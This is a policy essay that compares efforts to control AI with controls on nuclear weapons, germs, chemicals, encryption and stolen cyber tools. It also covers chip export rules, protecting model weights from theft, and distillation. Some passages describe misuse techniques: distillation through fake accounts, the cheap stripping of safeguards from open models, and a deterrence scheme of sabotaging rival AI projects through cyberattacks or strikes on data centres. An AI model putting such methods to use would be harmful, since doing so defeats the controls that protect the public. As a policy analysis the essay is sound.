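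Most of the organisations that publish this evidence have something to gain from it. CrowdStrike sells protection against the attacks it describes. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whose models it warns about, and WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. These interests don't make the cases false, and reporting that criminals and weapons builders used Claude does little to promote the company. But Anthropic chose which cases to include, and it had good reasons to withhold the countries, institutions and techniques in the biological ones, but outsiders can't check its judgement without them.

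Some researchers try to make up for the shortage of cases by imagining attacks in detail. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts tend to infer future dangers only from past ones, and so never consider many of the events they should assess. It proposes developing catastrophic scenarios systematically as part of estimating the risk. This helps analysts consider attacks that nobody has thought of, but it can't supply the missing numbers, and a vivid scenario may seem more likely than it is.

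In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Stephen Casper and colleagues imagine that terrorists have used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack for the first time, and consider which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They sketch two hypothetical attacks and make nine predictions about how the first real one may happen, worded so that events could prove them wrong. Most official warnings offer less than this, and the paper directs attention to choices that companies and governments can still change. But the predictions can be tested only after an attack, and they don't show how likely one is, since all nine could be right whether the chance of an attack by 2030 is 1% or 20%.

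## What past controls on weapons and encryption show

Governments have little experience of keeping AI from hostile states, gangs and terrorists, but they have spent 80 years trying to control other dangerous technologies. People who want to restrict AI usually cite nuclear weapons, which have spread slowly, while their opponents cite encryption, where American controls collapsed.

### Nuclear weapons

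In 1963 four countries had the bomb, and many people expected it to spread fast. In *The President's News Conference*, the American president, John F. Kennedy (1963), said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful". He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, so this was a warning more than a prediction. By the end of 1974 seven countries had built the bomb. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, lists nine countries with nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built weapons and then dismantled them.

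Nuclear controls concentrate on the plutonium or highly enriched uranium inside the bomb. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons designers want about 90%, so they need a plant to separate it from the rest, and supplier governments restrict sales of the equipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, five nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament. The other members renounced the bomb and got help with civilian nuclear power. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare those members' records with on-site measurements to check that no material has gone to weapons. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in one year, at over 1,400 facilities.

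Inspectors missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme that came to light only in 1991. An article in War on the Rocks describes the reforms that followed, including a new protocol to help inspectors find hidden work and stricter export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Washington Free Beacon judges the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more harshly, because four more countries have acquired the bomb since the original five. Three of them, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had a weapon before it took effect. Only North Korea joined, left and built a bomb. The treaty has a good record among its members, though countries that badly wanted the bomb had reason not to sign.

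Inspection also depends on a government's consent. Inspectors visited Iranian sites almost daily until Israel and the United States bombed the sites in June 2025. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, inspectors have since had access only to the Bushehr power plant. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors can't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, that stockpile contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's yardstick for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran could make about ten bombs if it still has the material and enriches it further.

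### Cheap centrifuges and stolen plans

Enriching uranium became much easier during these decades. The early American method used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). By the 1960s, Kemp says, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

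Kemp (2014) concludes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that outsiders would find it enormously difficult to detect a secret plant. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal people and equipment. If he is right, controls on technology stopped being the main barrier decades ago, and most countries lack the bomb because they haven't tried to get it.

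Bought or stolen centrifuge technology proved hard to use. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's enrichment programme, stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco and later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan's network slowed proliferation overall. The plans were incomplete and described a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned. They also lacked the designers' tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Pakistan needed about six years to get its centrifuge working, while countries that developed simpler ones themselves took two years on average.

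The customers fared worse, because they had fewer engineers and received used and broken parts. They all used the same components, so Western intelligence agencies knew what to look for. In 2003 the agencies tracked a shipment for Libya from the factory and intercepted it at sea. North Korea had more success by choosing a better design and making the parts at home, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium.

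Khan's customers got instructions for a machine that they then had to build, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight AI model gets a working system, including whatever skills it picked up in training. They need suitable hardware and some competence but don't have to understand how the developer made the model. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore a much greater barrier to training a model than to using a copy, although a terrorist who takes a model's advice on biology would still need such knowledge in the laboratory.

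### Why so few countries have the bomb

Scholars have three main explanations for nuclear restraint, and each suggests a different policy for AI. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasises supply. When many countries compete to sell nuclear technology, buyers can get better terms, including weaker conditions on use. Great powers can stop this by restraining the sellers, but they have to cooperate, which is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are rivals.

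Her theory fits the broad pattern. Seven countries acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, or about one every four years. Two did so from 1975 to 1990, or one every eight years, after the superpowers had begun to cooperate. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, one country acquired the bomb and one gave it up. But ten cases can't establish much, and the pace would also have slowed if the most determined countries had gone first.

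Other scholars give more credit to American pressure and protection. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, writes that the United States went to extraordinary lengths to slow, halt and reverse the spread of nuclear weapons. The methods he lists range from treaties and security guarantees to sanctions and preventive military action, and the United States used them on friends as well as enemies. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, thinks this record is a reason for calm. A new nuclear power has appeared every seven years on average, and the United States usually managed its allies' doubts by combining threats with reassurance. He is more worried about adversaries, because sanctions have become less effective and other governments trust American promises less.

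The third explanation is lack of desire. Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany all explored the idea of a bomb, and Montgomery suggests that they stopped largely because they had no clear reason to continue. This explanation is hard to separate from the second, since a country under American protection has less reason to want a bomb. Scott Sagan warns in his review of the field, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, that even the basic data about which countries started and abandoned programmes are uncertain.

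The supply explanation is discouraging for AI because several companies in two rival countries are competing to give away strong models. This resembles the open nuclear market of the 1950s more than the controlled one that followed. The explanations based on protection and desire give more reason to hope that governments can be restrained, but little reason to hope that terrorists can be. The United States could promise to defend West Germany, but it has nothing comparable to offer a cult that wants to kill as many people as possible.

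### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member, yet at about the time it joined, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western experts argued for years over whether to believe them. The West learned how big the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

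Negotiators later spent years designing an inspection system for the treaty. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection is serious, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy the evidence quickly. AI companies already raise the same concern about secrets when outside evaluators ask for full access.

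Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because armies need them by the tonne. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes and destroyed all of it under the OPCW's supervision. The United States finished last, in July 2023.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, shortly after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation shipped out and destroyed. But in April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible. Syrian forces also dropped chlorine, which countries need for treating water. The inspectors could confirm that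 Syria had destroyed what it declared, but not that it had declared everything.

Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons from Syria was still worthwhile, because Syria couldn't easily have replaced them. Deleting a dangerous AI model in front of inspectors achieves less, because the company could keep an equally capable copy on a few drives.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the mid-1970s, governments did most of the serious research in secret. Academics then published their own methods, and personal computers became fast enough to run them. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, mainly so its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages.

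The restrictions worked by limiting the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has

$$2^n$$

possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all. In the mid-1990s the export version of the Netscape web browser used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days with about 120 computers. The browser's American version used 128-bit keys, which would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to search. The stronger version cost the user almost nothing extra, so the rules kept foreign customers' protection weak without making strong protection scarce.

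The government also failed to keep encryption software in the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. His supporters printed the program's code in a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Protesters wore an encryption algorithm on their T-shirts, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Court rulings and changes of policy ended most of the controls by 2000.

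The controls left a security hole that outlasted them by 15 years. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade keys, which let attackers break into connections that users thought were secure. Intelligence agencies may have gained something in the meantime, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the collapse of export controls on encryption is a warning against trying to control software. It is a weaker guide to whether AI should be unrestricted, because encryption mostly protects people. Criminals can use it to hide what they do, but not to make a virus. If the controls had covered a program for breaking into banks, their collapse would have been much less welcome.

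The same essay describes how Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed outlawing the distribution of bomb-making instructions on the internet after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applies only to people who knowingly help someone commit a crime. A similar rule for AI would apply to someone who builds a model for a terrorist group, but not to a developer who publishes a general-purpose model without knowing who will misuse it.

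### Stolen cyber tools

America's National Security Agency (NSA) had better protection for its secrets than any AI company, and it still lost some of its best hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows to take over computers across a network without the user doing anything. The NSA controlled EternalBlue by keeping both the tool and the flaw secret, and it warned Microsoft once it learned of the theft.

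The events that followed in 2017 amount to a real case of what Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix | 0 |
| 14 April | A group called the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads | 105 |

WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Western governments blamed North Korea. Russian military intelligence launched NotPetya through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. Both attacks used a tool that a rival state had built, and both came within 11 weeks of the tool's publication.

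Defenders had 59 days before WannaCry to install a free update that would have protected them. Many organisations hadn't done so, often because they relied on old equipment or feared that an update would interrupt their work. Even after WannaCry, enough machines remained unprotected for NotPetya to start spreading, and it then stole passwords to reach computers that did have the update. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society dealt with earlier computer worms through better software and quicker updates, without restricting access to computers. That is true over a decade or so, but it didn't help the hospitals that still hadn't installed the update when WannaCry struck in 2017.

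### How AI compares

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology because both could cause irreversible catastrophes. It also notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread at little cost once someone releases the weights. A comparison therefore needs separate rows for training a leading model and for using one that someone else has published.

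| Technology | Scarce physical input | Cost of copying | Does a fixed capability get cheaper? | Visibility to inspectors | Civilian value | Favours attack or defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Very high | Yes, for enrichment | Good at declared sites, poor at small hidden ones | High for reactors, none for bombs | Attack |
| Biological weapons | Dangerous strains | Low, since germs multiply | Yes | Poor | Very high for the same skills and equipment | Attack |
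| Chemical weapons | Some ingredients | High, since armies need tonnes | Slowly | Good for stockpiles, poor for ordinary chemicals | High for many ingredients | Attack, if the victims have no masks |
| Encryption | None | Almost zero | Yes | Very poor | Very high | Defence |
| Stolen cyber tools | None | Almost zero | Yes, until a fix makes the tool useless | Very poor | Some, for testing security | Attack, until users install the fix |
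| Training a leading AI model | Advanced chips | High | Yes, quickly | Fairly good for large data centres | Very high | Differs by field |
| Using a published AI model | Modest numbers of chips | Almost zero | Yes, quickly | Very poor | Very high | Differs by field |

The table's two AI rows, for training a model and using a published one, match only on civilian value, falling cost and the balance between attack and defence. On the features that matter most for enforcement, training resembles a nuclear programme, while using a published model resembles encryption or a stolen cyber tool. Because AI has so much civilian value, broad controls on either would stop more harmless work than controls on nerve gas do.

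### A bomb that needs less uranium every year

Toner illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose that nuclear technology kept improving, so that every year a bomb needed less uranium and the uranium needed less enrichment. At first a government could watch the few places that had large quantities of uranium. Eventually it would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

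A hypothetical example illustrates how quickly this would happen. In it, a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium-235 at first, and the amount falls threefold a year, close to the rate at which better methods have reduced the computing power needed to train a model. Soil contains about three parts per million of uranium. Someone who could extract all of it would need to dig up the following amounts of soil.

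| Years later | Uranium-235 needed | Soil that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 kg | 1.2 million tonnes |
| 5 | 100 g | 4,800 tonnes |
| 10 | 0.4 g | 20 tonnes |
| 15 | 0.002 g | 80 kg |

If the amount of material needed to build a bomb kept shrinking, a government could spot the first excavation from space, but ten years later the bomb-maker would need only a couple of lorry loads. After 15 years, a large wheelbarrow would be enough. The amount needed for a real bomb can't keep shrinking like this, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass.

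Toner writes that nuclear technology "has not progressed in this way". This is true of the amount of uranium a bomb needs, but the centrifuges Kemp describes shrank the enrichment plant from an industrial complex to something the size of a cafeteria. Few countries took advantage of this, so cheaper technology doesn't always spread rapidly, at least among governments that have other reasons for restraint. But Toner's argument is about terrorists, and a $20 million plant with dozens of skilled staff is still out of reach for nearly all of them, although Aum Shinrikyo might have been able to afford one.

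Large clusters of chips are the part of AI that most resembles uranium enrichment. Training a leading model can take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Toner therefore sees some use for export controls on chips. She doubts that a chip's built-in software could stop terrorists, but thinks it may be a promising way to check whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement.

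Weights are like the soil in the table's last row, because a small amount of ordinary equipment is enough and no inspector could watch everyone who has it. Training methods fall in between, because companies keep some of them secret and even a published method takes skill to apply, as Khan's customers found with centrifuges. The need for skill may be a temporary barrier, since researchers change jobs and AI systems increasingly help with the work.

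Kapoor and Narayanan say that controls on AI would need rebuilding every few years, whereas the nuclear regime, once built, did not. They understate how much work the nuclear regime took, since its inspections and export rules were overhauled after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. But that overhaul came two decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, while a limit on AI training runs could be out of date within two years.

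### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Nuclear deterrence is a separate comparison because it concerns why countries don't use weapons they already have. During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could gain from starting a war. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence for AI called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of its superintelligence could endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have strong reasons to wreck such a project before it succeeded, and each state would hold back because it expected this. Rivals could start with spying and secret sabotage of training runs, move on to cyberattacks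 on a data centre's power supply or cooling system, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already in this position. To make it safer, they suggest that states agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

How reliable the sabotage must be depends on the prize. Suppose a state gains *G* if its project succeeds and loses *C* if a rival wrecks it, and that sabotage works with probability *s*. The threat deters the state only if

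$$sC > (1-s)G, \quad \text{or} \quad s > \frac{G}{G+C}$$

To deter a government, sabotage has to work more than half the time if the prize is as large as the potential loss, and more than 90% of the time if the prize is nine times as large. A government that believes superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance will be very hard to deter, unless it also fears losing control of what it builds.

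Critics doubt that sabotage could be so reliable. Peter Wildeford argued in 2025 that a rival would struggle to see how close a project was to superintelligence and couldn't be confident of stopping it. Unlike a missile launch, a decisive training run may look like any other. The victim could also keep copies of its model and code elsewhere and resume within weeks. Analysts at RAND warned that attacks on data centres could escalate. MAIM requires a rival to be willing to strike first, possibly against a country with nuclear weapons, whereas Cold War deterrence rewarded waiting.

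Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later that year in an article defending deterrence as the best option available. They argue that a state doesn't need perfect information, because large AI projects employ many people and companies guard them poorly, so spies can learn a good deal. A state also doesn't have to recognise superintelligence itself, since it could act when a rival lets AI systems carry out AI research without people. Uncertainty may also deter, because a government that doesn't know where its rival's limit lies has reason to stay well short of it. These replies are fair on spying but less convincing on the limit, because leading companies are automating their research gradually, and a rival might not know when to act until it was too late.

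Iran is the closest real test of whether sabotage can stop a dangerous technology. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, partly thanks to what Western agencies had learned from Khan's network. Fifteen years later Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs, so the sabotage had delayed the programme but not stopped it. The air strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage, but they ended the IAEA's inspections. Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and The Business Times notes that military action twice followed IAEA findings.

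This is a problem for MAIM, which needs rivals to be open about their data centres while threatening to attack each other's. A government that expects an inspection report to be used as a target list will hide what it can. Large data centres are harder to hide than uranium, so the problem may be less severe for AI, but it gives governments a reason to spread their computing power over many smaller sites.

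### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record supports controls on who builds the largest computing clusters, which require scarce equipment and have few builders. It gives much less support to the idea that governments could keep a published model from a small group. No past control regime has done anything comparable for long. The NSA couldn't keep its EternalBlue hacking tool from leaking, and export rules didn't stop the spread of encryption code, which people even printed on T-shirts.

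The Soviet germ programme is a strong argument against any AI treaty that relies on trust. Countries that agreed to limit training would need inspectors, who could count chips and measure electricity more easily than they could learn how a company used those chips. IAEA inspectors have a similar problem, since they can weigh uranium but can't see what a government intends to do with it. An AI treaty with inspections could still be useful if it made a large violation slow and expensive, roughly as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done.

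Delay is useful even where permanent control is impossible, but only if people use the time to prepare. The 59 days between the patch's release and the WannaCry attack would have been enough for most organisations to protect themselves if someone had made them install the patch. A government that restricts an AI model for six months but doesn't prepare its hospitals in that time will leave them similarly exposed.

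American alliances may be the most neglected part of the history of nuclear nonproliferation. Many countries that could have built the bomb chose not to, partly because they trusted the United States to defend them. A country with dependable access to the best American models would likewise have less reason to build its own or to rely on Chinese ones. The US government gave its allies a reason to do both in June 2026, when it cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models.

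## Controls on chips, model theft and open weights

In June 2026, a government order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models through a letter to the company. The order worked because Anthropic ran those models on its own computers. Other ways of getting advanced AI require different controls. Export rules can limit a rival state's access to chips, good security can keep thieves from taking model weights, and account checks can hinder distillation. None of these measures can restrict a model whose weights are already public.

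### Chip exports since 2022

American companies have needed a licence since October 2022 to sell their most powerful AI chips to China. The main test of a chip's power is its total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Here *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips a TPP of 15,832, or about 495 trillion steps a second at 16 bits. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800.

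Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fit the US export rules. The first version of the rules also limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and it kept the chips it had when the US government barred further sales to China in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed.

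In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on sales to China at half the number shipped to American customers. The government was also supposed to vet the buyers. According to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*, *The New York Times* visited the address of one approved company, New Matrix, and found an empty building. The company's owners have ties to a private equity firm on an American restricted list. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, pressed his staff to approve sales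 faster.

Few of these chips reached mainland China, largely because Beijing kept them out to support Chinese chipmakers. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

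Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that by November several large Chinese companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission. Nvidia then stopped shipping this generation of chips to China without giving a reason, although The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that it had sold $2.4 billion worth there in one quarter. 2026 is therefore a poor test of American controls, because Beijing's restrictions as well as Washington's could have left a Chinese developer short of chips.

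### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers buy chips through companies in third countries, falsify the paperwork and sometimes disguise the hardware. In a case that American prosecutors announced in December 2025, workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, SANDKYAN. The House Select Committee on China accuses Beijing of relying on "sophisticated smuggling networks" as well as legal purchases, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026).

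Nobody knows how many advanced chips are smuggled into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that is about right, smugglers delivered more chips in 2024 than a dozen big companies would have received in 2026 at 10,000 H200s each. Criminal cases can't narrow the range much, because they cover only smugglers who were caught.

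Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, and for years this appeared to be legal. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers. A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions.

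A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of 758 H200s. Sellers have to collect evidence of who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't answer, officials presume the seller knows that these companies have access above that threshold. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

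The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so it would still let a Chinese company rent chips there. Its legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies through third countries has been illegal since 2023, but it had earlier advised companies that selling computing time was outside its rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had asked Congress for a law giving it this power. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

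The threshold would obstruct a Chinese company that wants to match OpenAI's next model, since a leading model in 2026 can need hundreds of thousands of chips, but not one that wants to repeat what DeepSeek did two years ago. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 757 H200s, which is just below the limit.

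### How much delay do chip controls buy?

Suppose that controls divide a developer's computing power by *k*. Better methods still make its chips go further each year, by a factor *r*, and its stock of chips may still grow, by a factor *g*. The developer then reaches each capability later than it otherwise would, by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{\ln k}{\ln r + \ln g}$$

years. Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress in training methods gives an *r* of about 2.8. The other numbers in the table are invented.

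| Controls cut computing power to | Delay if the stock of chips stays the same | Delay if the stock triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 8 months | 4 months |
| A quarter | 16 months | 8 months |
| A tenth | 27 months | 13 months |

A cut in computing power therefore delays a rival by a fixed amount but doesn't stop it. China's overall lag of about six months is what one would expect if its developers had between a third and three-fifths of the leaders' effective computing power and were otherwise equal. They probably have less than that, and make up part of the difference through good engineering, published research and distillation. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money, and he had little reason to make American policy look effective.

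The measured lags don't prove that chip controls made them longer. Controls were in force throughout the period measured, and the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed anyway. Without controls the gap might have closed, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into training models efficiently. The controls also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, which could shorten the lag in the long run. An article in Just Security concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. That fits the evidence better than the claims of the controls' strongest supporters or of those who call them useless.

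Chip controls do very little against a small group that wants to run a downloaded model. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12} \times 4}{8} = 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

or 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so one server is just enough. That is about 1% of the number of chips at which the new rule begins to apply, and the rule covers only companies from certain countries anyway. If chips rent for $3 an hour each, a gang would pay $24 an hour. To stop it, a government would have to watch every customer who rents a single server.

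### Keeping weights from thieves

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. It sets out five levels of protection, each defined by the most capable attacker it is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who put modest effort into one target |
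| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations |

RAND thought companies would need help from governments' own security agencies to reach the fifth level.

One useful measure is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 2,000 gigabytes. If the company's network raises an alarm whenever more than one megabyte a second leaves, a thief needs about 23 days to copy the model unnoticed. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, along with more than 100 others. It said its new security standard was meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and it did not claim that the standard would keep out the most capable states.

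Outsiders have confirmed very little of this. If OpenAI and Anthropic are near the third level, as the *Financial Times*' unnamed sources say, an extortion gang would probably fail to steal a leading model, but a major intelligence service that made it a priority would probably succeed. OpenAI was slow to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests it might also be slow to notice an intruder trying to stay hidden.

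No theft of a leading closed model is publicly known, though a state that had stolen one would have good reason to hide it. The known leaks came from people the developer had trusted. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first Llama model, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. RAND's levels mostly concern the developer's own defences, but a developer that sends weights to partners or governments also depends on the recipients' security.

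Of all these controls, weight security has the clearest link to the lag between closed models and open ones. An actor who can't steal a closed model has to wait for an open model to catch up, which took four to seven months in mid-2026. If an intelligence service steals the weights, its state gains those months, but terrorists gain nothing unless somebody publishes the stolen file.

### Distillation through ordinary accounts

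A company that distils a rival's model looks much like any other customer. It opens accounts under false names or buys access from resellers who control thousands of them, then spreads its questions across these accounts so that none attracts attention. It chooses questions that exercise the skills it wants to copy, such as writing code or planning a long task.

Collecting another company's model's answers to train on costs far less than training a leading model. In February 2026, Anthropic complained of 16 million such exchanges, attributing about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens and cost $20 per million tokens, all 16 million would have cost about $640,000.

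In November 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" depends on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the committees also complain that American data-labelling companies sell training data to Chinese developers.

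These accusations and Moonshot's denial could both be partly right. A company might use a rival's answers to test or refine a model without depending on them, and it might prefer not to admit breaking the rival's terms of use.

An experiment in DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model gives some idea of how much distillation can add. DeepSeek trained the same medium-sized Qwen model in two ways. The model solved 47% of the problems in an American mathematics contest after practising on problems with automatic rewards for correct answers. When DeepSeek instead trained it on answers from the much stronger R1, it solved 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Training on 800,000 selected examples, far fewer than Anthropic says Moonshot or MiniMax collected, therefore brought a weaker model close to R1's performance on one kind of task.

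But this worked because the teacher was much stronger than the student, and the student still ended up weaker than the teacher. A developer whose model is already close to the frontier has less to gain. The amount of copying also doesn't match the results well, since MiniMax supposedly collected by far the most, yet the strongest Chinese models of 2026 came from other companies. In hacking, developers can also produce their own training examples, and Moonshot and Z.ai both attribute large recent gains to further training. Distillation probably helps Chinese developers follow faster, perhaps by weeks or a few months, but the public evidence doesn't show that it accounts for much of their speed.

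American companies can make their models harder to copy by banning suspicious accounts and showing customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which is less useful than the full reasoning for training another model. These measures hinder rival developers, but they don't hinder a criminal who downloads a finished model.

### Where the law can still act on open weights

A developer can't recall published weights, and users rename them and build them into other products. The company behind Cursor, an American coding tool, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The House committees note that someone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's strongest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

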